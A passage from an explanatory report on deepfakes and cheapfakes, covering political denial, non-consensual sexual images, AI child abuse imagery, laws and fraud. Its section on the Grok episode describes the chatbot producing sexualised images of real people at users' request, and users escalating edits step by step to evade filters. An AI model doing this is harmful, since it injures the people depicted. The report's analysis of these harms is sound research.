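The lie raised leadership ratings by an average of 1.22 points, a large effect of about one standard deviation. It also made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated. Even after reading Phelan's apology, participants were on average undecided about whether his video was genuine, at the scale's midpoint of 4.

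Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only about a sixth of the gain from the lie came from convincing people that the video was fake. The deepfake claim raised that belief by 0.94 points, and each extra point of belief went with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher, which accounts for about 0.94 × 0.22 ≈ 0.2 of the 1.22-point gain. The rest may come from the comparison with an apology, because a politician who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed the scandal, and people may well think less of her for it.

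Grohmann and colleagues had no comparison group that read no response, so they could not separate the reward for lying from the penalty for confessing, and they recommend adding one. Schiff and colleagues had such a group for video and found little or no liar's dividend compared with it, so the two studies disagree less than it first seems. The German participants were also mostly students who could not vote for either politician and had no loyalty to them.

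Neither study found that a false claim of fakery reduced trust in the media. Ridout fears that voters will stop believing anything, and Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that people who see more artificial media may also care less about what is true. Exposure to one denial in one survey is too little to test either worry. In the German study, people who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media slightly less (a correlation of −0.20), but distrustful people may be quicker to suspect manipulation.

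Cheapfakes can produce the liar's dividend too. Most of the responses that Schiff and colleagues tested would work as well for a doctored quotation as for a deepfake, and the dividend was clearest for text, which can be faked without AI. In November 2017, before most people had heard of deepfakes, The New York Times reported that Trump had privately questioned whether the "Access Hollywood" tape was authentic, although he had apologised for his remarks on it a year earlier. Phelan and Comey could have answered the charge of drunkenness by claiming that someone had slowed down the footage, as had happened to Pelosi.

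Blaming AI is harder to check than blaming an edit or a misleading date. A politician who says that a clip is old, cut or slowed down implies that a different original exists, and journalists can ask to see it. If the politician instead says that AI made the whole clip, the implication is that there is no original, so its absence proves nothing. Politicians can also use the AI excuse to disown audio recordings of private conversations, which was once hard to do unless a good mimic could plausibly have made them. The excuse only requires the public to believe that deepfakes are common and convincing. Warnings before the 2024 elections helped spread that belief, although cheapfakes still far outnumbered deepfakes that year.

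## Sexual images made without consent

A sexual fake can harm the person it shows even if nobody believes it, as the Reddit face swaps did in 2017. A correction, the main remedy for a political fake, therefore does much less for the victim of a sexual one.

Some of these images aren't deepfakes in the strict sense, because everyone who sees them knows they are false. This section groups them with deepfakes because they look like photographs and do the same kinds of harm.

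### Harm without deception

The most basic wrong is that the victim, usually a woman, loses control over her own likeness. Someone else decides that she will appear naked and who will see her. Labeling the picture "AI-generated" doesn't correct this, because she still has no say in either decision.

In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman described a difficulty for this view, which he called the "pervert's dilemma". Most people think it is permissible to have a private sexual fantasy about someone without asking. If a man makes a sexual deepfake of a woman, shows nobody and deletes it, the result seems much like a fantasy, yet most people think he has done something wrong. Öhman answered that the wrong becomes visible only when the practice is considered as a whole, as part of the unequal treatment of women. Another answer is that the file, unlike a thought, could leak, so the man exposes the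 woman to a risk she never accepted. That answer is weaker if he deletes the file at once, but few known cases are so private.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans strongly opposed both making and sharing such images, especially ones that depict sexual acts.

Humiliation depends on other people seeing the image, whether or not they believe it is real. A girl whose classmates pass around a fabricated nude of her has to sit in a room with people who have seen it, and even if they know it is fake, that is little comfort. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, tells victims that the abuse is no less significant because the content is "not real".

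Research on victims often covers genuine and fabricated images together. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, a term that includes both. The harms included immediate distress, isolation, ruptured relationships and a sense of existential threat. Fabricated images may cause all of these, but the interviews are weak evidence that they cause them as severely as genuine ones do.

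In 2012, when she was 18, the Australian campaigner Noelle Martin discovered that strangers had taken ordinary photographs of her from the internet and pasted her face into pornography. This was five years before the word "deepfake" came into use, so severe harm of this kind doesn't require AI.

Coercion depends more on deception, because a threat to publish a fake has less power if every viewer will recognise it as fake. But the victim may doubt that everyone will, or may dread people seeing it at all. James Strahler, an Ohio man, harassed women with fabricated sexual images and posted some of the images on an anonymous adult website. One message quoted in Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* gave the recipient an hour to stop it all by sending a topless picture of herself. A blackmailer can use a fake in this way to obtain a real image, then use the real image for further threats.

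Sexual fakes can also drive people out of public life. In April 2018 a pornographic video with the face of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread widely online. Later that year she wrote in HuffPost that she had become much more cautious about what she posted. A woman who expects another such video whenever she speaks has a reason to keep quiet, even if her readers know the videos are fake.

A label saying that the image is fake can remove one part of the harm, the false belief that the woman shown posed for it or slept with the man in it. Because of that belief, she could lose a job or, in some families, her safety. But people may still be influenced by an image they know is fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, about half of the people who accepted that a confession was a deepfake still relied on it.

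### Leaks, false names, pasted faces and generated nudes

The table compares leaked genuine images, which are neither cheapfakes nor deepfakes, with the main kinds of fake.

| Means | Kind | What the offender needs | Does the harm depend on belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking a genuine image | Not a fake | An intimate image of the victim | No |
| Putting her name on another woman's image | Cheapfake | A suitable picture and a caption | Mostly |
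| Pasting her face by hand | Cheapfake | A portrait, a matching nude and some skill | Only partly |
| AI face swap | Deepfake | A portrait and existing pornography | Only partly |
| AI nude from a clothed photograph | Deepfake | One ordinary photograph | Only partly |

False captions are the most common method in news and politics, but they are much less useful for sexual abuse. In January 2019, people shared a photograph of a woman's feet in a bath, falsely claiming it was a nude selfie by the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Once viewers know the feet are another woman's, nothing in the picture connects it to Ocasio-Cortez, whereas a pasted or generated nude still shows the victim's face after everyone has learned that it is fake.

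Pasting and face swaps also harm the performer whose body the maker used. She may have agreed to appear in the original film, but not to have a stranger's face put on her body.

To leak an intimate picture, an offender must first have received it, taken it secretly or stolen it, so many offenders are former partners. A person who has never taken a nude photograph is fairly safe from a leak, but a tool that generates a nude from a clothed picture removes that protection. Anyone with a school portrait or a holiday photograph online is a possible victim, and the offender may be a stranger.

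### What AI changed

Fontana and colleagues explain that an offender once had to find a specialised tool, use it in private and publish the result somewhere else. Each step took some effort and gave the offender time to reconsider. After xAI added image editing to Grok on X in December 2025, a user could make and publish a sexual image with one public reply under a woman's photograph.

When each image takes less work, one person can make far more of them. Strahler used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone to create over 700 illicit images for a single website, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). If each image took an hour to make by hand, 700 would take more than four months of full-time work.

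Children can also make sexual deepfakes. In 2024 a youth court in Spain gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation for making and spreading AI nudes of girls in the town of Almendralejo. South Korean police reported that about 80% of the people they arrested over sexual deepfakes that year were teenagers. That figure may overstate teenagers' share of offenders, because police may find it easier to identify a pupil than an anonymous adult, and there is no comparable figure for hand-edited images. But AI has probably lowered the age of offenders, because a 13-year-old who couldn't convincingly paste a face onto another body can easily upload a photograph to an AI tool.

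There is good reason to expect AI to increase the number of victims, although no consistent data series counts them from before 2017 to the present. Abusers who edited images by hand could already target people they had never met, as happened to Martin, but they had to start again for each new victim. With AI, they need little more than another photograph to add a victim.

### What surveys can count

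Surveys can reach people who never reported the abuse. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries for *Non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery*. Of these, 2.2% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes, and 1.8% admitted some form of offending.

In a 2025 paper, also based on more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, Umbach, Henry and Beard found that 22.6% had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse, including threats. If that figure is comparable with the earlier 2.2%, people who knew of a fabricated image made up roughly a tenth of all victims. Many people never learn that someone has made a fake of them, so the true share could be higher. Both papers predate the Grok episode.

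The figure appears to be higher among teenagers and young adults. Thorn, an American child protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a report published in 2025, and about 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. This survey and the adult one differ in ages, countries and questions, so the gap of nearly four percentage points doesn't precisely measure the added risk to young people.

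None of these figures reliably separates AI from hand editing. Victims can seldom tell from the finished picture how it was made, and they can't report the difference if "deepfake" is the only word in the questionnaire for a fake nude.

The abuse was already common before AI tools were widely available. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, cites a 2019 estimate that up to one in ten people had engaged in similar behaviour. It discusses genuine, photoshopped and AI-made images together, so the estimate does not indicate how many of the images were fake.

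In a well-known count, *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% as non-consensual pornography. The figure is now out of date because the count came before text-to-image generators and commercial voice cloning were widespread. It shows what people used deepfake video for in 2019, but not what share of sexual fakes were deepfakes, because it left out pictures pasted together by hand.

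### The Grok episode

Around the start of 2026, X users posted huge numbers of requests for Grok to undress people or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that it had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

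X then limited the feature to paying users and said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. To measure what was still happening in February and March, Fontana and colleagues used ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies at random times, collecting about 2 million conversations. In 50,041 of these, Grok had made an image that they could still retrieve. Qwen3.5, a model that reads text and images, flagged 2,643 conversations. A human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of those, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced one.

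| Count | Period | Total examined or estimated | Sexualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days around New Year | 4.6 million images | 65% |
| The New York Times | 9 days around New Year | 4.4 million images | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | 3.05% |

The fall from 65% to 3% exaggerates the effect of X's restrictions. The campaign group didn't examine users' requests, so its figure of 3 million may include images of invented people and of users who wanted sexualised pictures of themselves. Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people, but in 57 of their cases the users presented themselves as the person shown. Excluding those cases leaves 1,469 conversations, or 2.94%.

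Fontana and colleagues couldn't retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, but this explains little of the difference. Even if all 1,436 had been abusive, the share would still have been under 6%. The restrictions probably helped, but the abuse continued throughout the five weeks.

Nine of the 839 users involved in the confirmed cases accounted for a fifth of those cases, about 34 each. Banning those nine would have stopped more abuse than banning several hundred of the users who made only one request.

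Users often asked for a series of small changes. About 60% of the abusive conversations included a request for more revealing clothing, and 42% included a request to remove clothing or show more of the body. Other requests were to change a pose or make fabric transparent. A filter that looks only for the word "naked" would miss many of these requests, and one that checks each message separately could miss a series of edits that gradually becomes sexual.

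About 81% of the people targeted appeared feminine, and 86% of the conversations targeted a single person. The researchers' model classed nearly a quarter of the targets as private individuals, but it identified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time in a manual check. The finding that some victims were private people is therefore much more reliable than the estimate of how many were.

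### AI-generated images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds and removes child sexual abuse material online. In the first half of 2026, it identified 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition of such material, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was 4,512, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

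The half-year total is 40% above the previous full year's, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. But 2025 was an unusual year for comparison, because the number of images fell by about a third while the number of videos rose sharply. The IWF found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that year, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). This implies a 2024 total of about 7,040. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* reports only 13 videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Compared with 2024, the monthly rate for images in early 2026 was still about 1.8 times as high.

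These are counts of what analysts found, and finding one large collection can change them considerably. They also don't measure how many children are affected, since one child may appear in hundreds of images and some images may show no identifiable child.

Most of the material the IWF handles apparently isn't AI-generated. It confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). If each of the 8,029 AI items had come in a separate report, they would account for 2.6% of reports. AI's share of all the images could differ, because one report can contain many images. The non-AI material is mostly recordings of real abuse, which aren't cheapfakes either.

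British under-18s can ask a helpline called Report Remove to block sexual images of themselves. It received 397 reports in 2025 that included imagery the child believed was faked, and 420 in the first half of 2026, according to IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026). Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 2026 reports included imagery that legally counted as abuse material. The helpline added its question about faked images in 2025, so some of the increase may come from children becoming more likely to use it. The figures also don't separate AI from other forms of editing.

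By October 2026, Report Remove had already received more sexual extortion reports than in all of 2025, and 95% involved boys, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. In a common form of the crime, the criminal poses as a girl and persuades a boy to send a genuine picture, which requires no image editing. AI nudes could make this first step unnecessary, but the total doesn't show how often that happens because it doesn't separate fabricated images from real ones.

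### Whether the cheaper methods are more common

Most non-consensual sexual images are probably still made without AI, since so many victims report abuse involving genuine images, which are not cheapfakes. Among fabricated images, deepfakes very likely outnumber cheapfakes by now, although nobody appears to have measured this with a representative sample sorted by method.

The scale of the Grok episode is the best evidence. If a practised editor could paste together a convincing picture in ten minutes, producing 3 million would take 500,000 hours, or about 5,700 people working eight hours a day for 11 days. Even if half of the pictures showed invented people or users themselves, the rest would still take about 2,800 editors over the same period. These pictures came from just one chatbot, and specialised nudification services were operating at the same time.

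Hand-edited images and AI nudes may both be undercounted, because abusers can share them in private groups that researchers never see. Abusers have no obvious reason to keep editing by hand, which is slower, though a few skilled editors may prefer the control it gives them, and others may do it to avoid a service's filters or records.

Most fake sexual images made without consent take little skill to make, and most of those are made with AI. Generating a nude from a photograph with AI takes less skill than pasting one together by hand. Deepfakes are therefore the more common kind if the terms are defined by whether AI was used, but someone who uses "cheapfake" to mean any easy fake would conclude that cheapfakes are more common.

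### The law in December 2026

Laws against these images apply at different stages: making, sharing, hosting, and supplying the tool.

| Law | In force | What it covers | Hand-edited images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal offence | May 2025 | Publishing, or threatening to publish | Yes, if they look authentic |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | 19 May 2026 | Hosting after a victim's request | Yes |
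| England and Wales, creation offence | 6 February 2026 | Making an image or asking for one | Yes |
| England and Wales, tools offence | 29 June 2026 | Making or supplying a generator | Not limited to AI |
| EU AI Act ban | 2 December 2026 | Supplying or using certain AI systems | No |

The American offence applies to genuine images as well as "digital forgeries". A forgery can be made with any software, or by altering an authentic picture, so an image edited in Photoshop can qualify. But a reasonable person must find the result indistinguishable from an authentic picture. Publishing a crude composite may therefore be legal under this Act, even though it humiliates the victim. The Act also doesn't punish someone who makes a fake of an adult but never publishes it or threatens to.

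Strahler's guilty plea in April 2026 led to the first conviction under the Take It Down Act, according to *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse, so his sentence is a poor guide to the likely sentence for publishing one fake of an adult.

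Platforms that receive a valid request must remove an intimate image and any known identical copies within 48 hours. Victims could previously expect much less. In an audit cited by Fontana and colleagues, X went three weeks without removing any of the sexual images that researchers reported as non-consensual, but quickly removed those they reported as copyright violations. The limit to identical copies may be a weakness, because an abuser can generate a slightly different picture and the victim may have to make a new request.

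The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty. It opened a website for complaints in May and later sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools (FTC, 2026). The FTC says violations can cost up to $53,088 each. In the letters, it accuses the companies of failing to give victims a way to request removal, so a company could apparently comply with this duty and still sell its tool. The FTC was still inviting complaints in September (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

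It is too early to say how well the Act works. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums where people made sexual fakes. It found that new US regulation had not suppressed the activity. People who post on such forums may be unusually committed, so the law could still deter a schoolboy or a casual chatbot user.

Some American states have tried to restrict the tools used to make these images. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps but argues that the law is far too broad and violates free speech.

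In England and Wales, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* makes it a crime to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, even if no one shares it. Asking someone to create one is also a crime, even if they never do. The image must appear to be a photograph or film, but the law doesn't specify a technology, so it covers a face pasted by hand. Edits that reveal nothing new, such as brightening the background, are exempt. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, sharing a photograph that "appears to show" someone in an intimate state was already a separate offence.

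The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, to make or supply a "thing" for use as a generator of such images. A "thing" can be a program or a service. An ordinary photo editor shouldn't qualify, because a reasonable person wouldn't think its maker supplied it for this purpose. A service advertising fake nudes pasted together by hand might qualify, though a court would have to decide. Suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. The Act also creates an offence covering generators of child abuse images, but that part was not yet in force in late July.

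The EU ban is newer and narrower. Since 2 December 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has prohibited companies from supplying AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also covers general systems, even those advertised for other purposes, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Euronews (2026).

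The ban applies only to AI systems, so it doesn't cover hand-edited images. It also excludes partial nudity if no intimate parts are visible, which would leave out many of the bikini pictures that Grok made. The law in England and Wales covers somewhat more, because it can treat a person covered only by underwear as in an intimate state.

The EU ban may also not cover the individuals who make most of these images. The AI Act's obligations for users don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A pupil who makes a nude of a classmate would probably fall under national criminal law instead. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise making and publicly sharing fabricated material that shows someone in sexually explicit activity, if it is likely to cause serious harm.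 It covers hand editing as well as AI, but member states have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

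## Fraud and forged evidence

Unlike a sexual fake, a fraudster's fake works only if it fools a person or a piece of software, though it usually needs to do so only briefly. It may have to fool one employee until the money has left the account, one claims handler until the insurer pays, or one piece of software for the few seconds it takes to compare a face with a passport. A picture that strangers on X would show to be fake within an hour may be good enough. But the person it has to fool often has a procedure to follow, such as ringing back before making a payment.

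### The Arup video call

The best-known deepfake fraud began in early 2024 at Arup, an engineering and design firm with over 18,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024). An employee in the finance department of its Hong Kong office received a message from someone posing as the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The message invited him to a video conference about confidential transactions, the trade magazine Construction Management reports. He first suspected phishing, a message from a criminal posing as a trusted sender, according to HKU's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024).

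On the call he saw and heard what seemed to be the finance chief and other colleagues he recognised. Police said all of them were fakes made using past video conferences. The call removed his doubts, and he sent HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud only when he spoke to head office.

Police received a report on 29 January and had made no arrests a week later, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The South China Morning Post reports that they had not seen a fake video conference used in such a scheme before. Arup identified itself as the victim in May. In a statement to CNN, carried by KTVZ, it confirmed that the fraudsters had used "fake voices and images" but said its internal systems had not been compromised.

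Only the call depended on AI. One lookalike was enough to fool Dutch members of parliament in 2021, but a fraudster could hardly have found several people who looked and sounded like colleagues the employee knew. The rest of the fraud relied on ordinary deceit, with a message in the boss's name and a demand for confidentiality that gave the employee a reason not to ask anyone in the office.

AI was still probably decisive, because the employee already distrusted the message. A less suspicious person might have paid without a call, as the victims of many email frauds do. If he had phoned head office on a number he already had, he would probably have discovered the fraud before the first transfer, however good the fakes were.

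AI's part in a larger loss in 2026 is less clear. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Fideuram, a private bank in the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, lost nearly €100 million after its chairman mistook a scammer for a lawyer. *Deepfake Attack* (CaraComp, 2026) puts the loss at €95 million and attributes it to a phone call in a cloned voice. CaraComp sells face-recognition software, so it has a commercial interest in alarming stories about deepfakes. If the chairman didn't know the lawyer's voice, any confident caller might have deceived him without voice cloning.

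### Bosses and relatives in the official figures

Without AI, a scammer can impersonate a boss by sending an email that seems to come from the boss's account. A scammer can also phone someone and claim to be a grandchild in trouble, hoping the victim will attribute the unfamiliar voice to distress. A voice clone makes either impersonation more convincing.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and includes an AI category for the first time. The table compares AI-related losses with the totals. Business email compromise is fraud in which criminals divert payments by breaking into or imitating a company's email, phone or video-meeting accounts.

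| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related complaints | All losses | AI-related losses | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | 626 | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
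| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

"AI-related" means only that the complaint mentions AI. The category would presumably include someone who lost money to a bogus "AI trading" program, even if the fraudster used no AI, but would exclude someone who never realised that a voice was cloned. It also includes emails written by chatbots, which aren't deepfakes.

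Most business email compromise probably doesn't involve deepfakes. Even if victims had missed nine AI cases of average size for every one they reported, AI would account for only about 10% of the losses.

Losses in the AI cases averaged about $224,000 per complaint, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise as a whole. Criminals may save AI for richer targets, or victims may be more likely to discover that AI was used because they investigate large losses more carefully. With only 135 complaints, a few large cases could also explain the difference. A single loss the size of Arup's would make up most of the $30 million total.

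The FBI puts reported losses from "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice pleads with relatives for help, at just over $5 million. In December 2025, it also warned about criminals who use altered photographs as "proof of life" in invented kidnappings. People aged 60 and over accounted for 39% of AI-related losses and 37% of all losses, so AI fraud doesn't appear to affect older people much more than other online fraud does.

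British figures show a similar pattern. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the banking trade association UK Finance, records 197 cases of "CEO fraud" in 2025, with losses of £5.6 million, down from 277 cases and £11.9 million in 2024. Losses from scams in which the criminal posed as the police or the victim's bank fell by 18% to £55.5 million. The figures don't separate AI from other methods, but cheap voice clones evidently didn't cause a wave of successful impersonations.

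Bank controls may be part of the reason. Before a transfer, many British banks check whether the payee's name matches the account and warn customers about common scams. These controls apply to the payment, so they can work however convincing the voice on the phone was. But Arup's loss of about £20 million was more than three times Britain's total for CEO fraud in 2025, so one case of that size could reverse the trend in losses.

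### Fake investment advertisements

Fraudsters have long put celebrities' photographs next to invented quotations or made-up news articles. With AI, they can make a video of the celebrity recommending an investment. CaraComp's *Deepfake Video Scam* (2026) reports that a businessman in Kozhikode, India, sent fraudsters about 14.5 million rupees in 30 payments after watching a deepfake of the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman. This account also comes from a company blog, so its details are less certain than those of the Arup case.

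A fraudulent advertisement can succeed even if only a few viewers respond. The fraud that follows usually relies on older methods. The FBI describes cryptocurrency schemes in which victims see false profits on a fake trading platform, invest more, and then have to pay "taxes" and fees when they try to withdraw. A deepfake may attract the victims, but scammers still spend weeks or months persuading them.

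The FBI says that fraudsters also use AI to generate thousands of different conversations with prospective victims. The $632 million in AI-related investment losses therefore includes an unknown amount from schemes that used AI-written messages but no fake picture or voice.

In Britain, losses to investment scams rose by 40% in 2025 to a record £221.5 million, across 14,893 cases. UK Finance attributes the growth to fraudulent advertisements and social media posts that promise high returns, but doesn't say how many used deepfakes. Banks record a case only once they have confirmed the fraud, so some of the scams counted in 2025 began years earlier.

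Checking the payee's name is less useful here than in CEO fraud, because the victim intends to pay the account's owner. Early payments may also be too small to look unusual. Stopping the advertisement is more promising. UK Finance reports that sharing intelligence with one large platform increased the detection of fraudulent advertisements by 30%. It is hard to tell how much this helped without knowing how many advertisements the platform missed.

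### Receipts, damage photographs and insurance claims

Many organisations accept photographs in place of objects and documents. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, gives the examples of damaged cars, expense receipts, cheques and passports. The person checking a £40 receipt may glance at it for a few seconds, so a forgery doesn't have to be very good.

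*The White Lie Effect*, by the British insurer Admiral, lists recent false claims that used fakes made with and without AI. One customer submitted photographs from the internet of damaged luggage, which is miscaptioned media. Others used Photoshop to add damage to designer shoes and to the back of a car, and another used an AI filter to make a watch look broken. Admiral describes many of the manipulated images as amateurish, but it may be catching mainly the bad ones.

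AI has made little difference to what these claimants can do, because someone with Photoshop could already add a scratch to a photo of a watch. It has mostly reduced the time and skill required. It makes a larger difference when the whole scene is false. In June, Allianz UK (2026) described an £80,000 claim for a kitchen that had supposedly flooded. The claimant's photograph showed the entire floor under water, but the ripples were inconsistent and the reflections didn't match the cabinets. Investigators also found that the repair invoices were fake, that the property had already needed major renovation, and that the kitchen had never flooded.

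The insurer confirms the fraud and presents it as an example of AI image manipulation, which makes this a firmer case from 2026 than Fideuram. The photograph alone might have passed, but the claim failed because it also had to match the invoices and the condition of the house, neither of which an image generator could change.

Claims handlers should also look beyond the image by contacting the businesses named on invoices, according to Zurich's *Insurance must prepare for a rise in deepfake AI fraud*. Fraudulent claims for written-off cars once required a real collision, but the insurer's head of fraud describes criminals who find pictures of such cars on salvage websites, edit in a different number plate and claim for the car.

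Insurers often call conventionally edited pictures "shallowfakes", but the main published totals don't count them separately:

| Source | Fraud detected | Information about edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Allianz UK, 2025 | Over 34,200 cases, £174 million | Examples only |
| Aviva, including Direct Line, 2025 | Over 18,400 suspect claims, £233 million | "A growing number" with AI images or manipulated documents |
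| Admiral, 2025 | £86.8 million | Examples only |
| Association of British Insurers, 2024 | 98,400 claims, £1.16 billion | No separate count |

The industry total comes from Insurance Business' *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis*. Most of the frauds that insurers describe don't depend on edited photographs. Allianz UK (2026) names staged crashes, exaggerated injuries and bogus brokers among its main trends, and says staged accidents rose by 84%. By contrast, Aviva (2026) reports a move away from staged collisions and towards inflated bills for repairs, car hire and injuries.

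The most quoted figure about shallowfakes is a rise of 300%. PetaPixel's *Fraudsters Are Editing Photos of Damaged Vehicles to Claim Insurance* (2024) uses it for altered pictures of cars reported by Allianz and Zurich. Auto Express' *AI drives major rise in car insurance fraud as criminals fake evidence* says both that such cases have "trebled" and that they have risen by as much as 300%, which would mean they had quadrupled. Neither article gives a starting number, so the increase could be from 10 cases to 40 or from 10,000 to 40,000.

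AI fraud will also seem to increase if insurers now use "AI" for edits they once called shallowfakes, even if customers submit the same pictures. In 2024 PetaPixel showed a picture from a tradesman's social media page, with damage added to the bumper, as an example of shallowfakes made with phone apps and programs such as Photoshop. In 2026 Allianz UK described what seems to be the same case, but said the fraudsters had used "AI photo editing".

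Figures from companies that sell fraud detection need similar caution. *The new face of insurance fraud?*, written by Hall for the software company SAS, gives £84,000 as the average cost of a fake claim and attributes the figure to the payments company Adyen. *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud* (Recamara, 2026) reports that British insurers detected 84,400 fraudulent claims worth £1.1 billion in 2023, an average of about £13,000 each. Somebody may therefore have mistaken the number of claims for their average cost.

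### Identity documents and faces

To open an account remotely, a customer may have to submit a photo of an identity document and a selfie or short video. A criminal can try to pass this check with an edited scan, or with a stolen document and someone who resembles its owner. AI also lets the criminal generate an image of a document or imitate the owner's face.

Allianz UK found that a car insurance applicant had used a stolen identity and sent an AI-generated photograph of a driving licence. The stolen identity mattered as much as the forgery, since an invented name might not have matched any record. Allianz doesn't say how it detected the fraud.

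BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, warn in a foreword to the British banking report that criminals use deepfakes when opening accounts. They also mention "selfie injections", in which criminals feed the checking software a prepared image instead of a live one from the camera. They don't say how often either method succeeds.

The banks' figures show no surge in successful cases. Losses from card accounts that criminals opened in other people's names fell by 17% in 2025 to £16.1 million, and the number of cases fell by 13% to 21,141. However, these figures cover only card cases in which someone lost money, so they would exclude an account that a criminal opened with a false face and used to receive the proceeds of another fraud.

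Some banks also recognise customers by voice. Telephone banking fraud fell by 53% to £7.9 million, its lowest level on record. UK Finance credits voice-recognition software with part of the fall, but notes that fewer people use telephone banking. The drop suggests that voice clones hadn't made these systems useless by 2025, but it doesn't show how well the software resists them.

Deepfakes are also used in remote job interviews. The FBI describes candidates whose lips don't match their speech, or who cough without the cough appearing on screen. It recorded 691 AI-related employment complaints, with losses of $12.6 million. It thinks the usual aim is to get into a company's private network, so the direct losses may understate the harm. Without AI, a stand-in could take the interview, but the employer might notice when a different person started work.

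### When AI is worth using

A fraudster's expected gain from one attempt is

G = p × V − c

where p is the chance of success, V the payoff and c the cost. Suppose a plain email costs 10p and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A call in a cloned voice succeeds five times in 1,000 but costs £50, nearly all of it for the time spent preparing and making the call. These numbers are invented. Of the payoffs in the table, £28,000 is roughly the average loss in a British CEO fraud, and £20 million is roughly Arup's loss.

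| Payoff | Expected gain from an email | Expected gain from a cloned-voice call |
|---|---|---|
| £500 | £0.40 | −£47.50 |
| £28,000 | £27.90 | £90 |
| £20 million | about £20,000 | about £99,950 |

The call costs £49.90 more than an email and raises the chance of success by 0.004, so it is the better choice if success is worth more than £49.90 ÷ 0.004 = £12,475. Below that, the email is better.

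This calculation assumes one attempt per target. With a long list of companies that would each pay £28,000 if fooled, the fraudster could send 500 emails for the price of one call. The expected gain would be 500 × £27.90 = £13,950, compared with £90 from the call. Plain email can therefore be more profitable even when a voice clone is five times as likely to fool any one person. The clone is more useful when there are few worthwhile targets, or when more emails would only make the target suspicious.

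The Arup fraudsters used both methods, sending an email and then faking a video call. The employee doubted the email, and another would probably have achieved little, so the call was worth its cost even with a small chance of success. Criminals can send cheap messages to many people and save expensive fakes for rich targets who reply. This could explain why the average loss was higher in the FBI's AI-related email cases, though there are other possible explanations.

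The calculation is simpler for forged photographs. An AI image costs a few pence, while a good manual edit can take hours. If both are equally likely to fool a claims handler, AI is the better choice for a claim of any size, at least for someone who can't edit pictures quickly. The main drawback of either is the risk of prosecution, which the formula includes only if c covers more than money spent.

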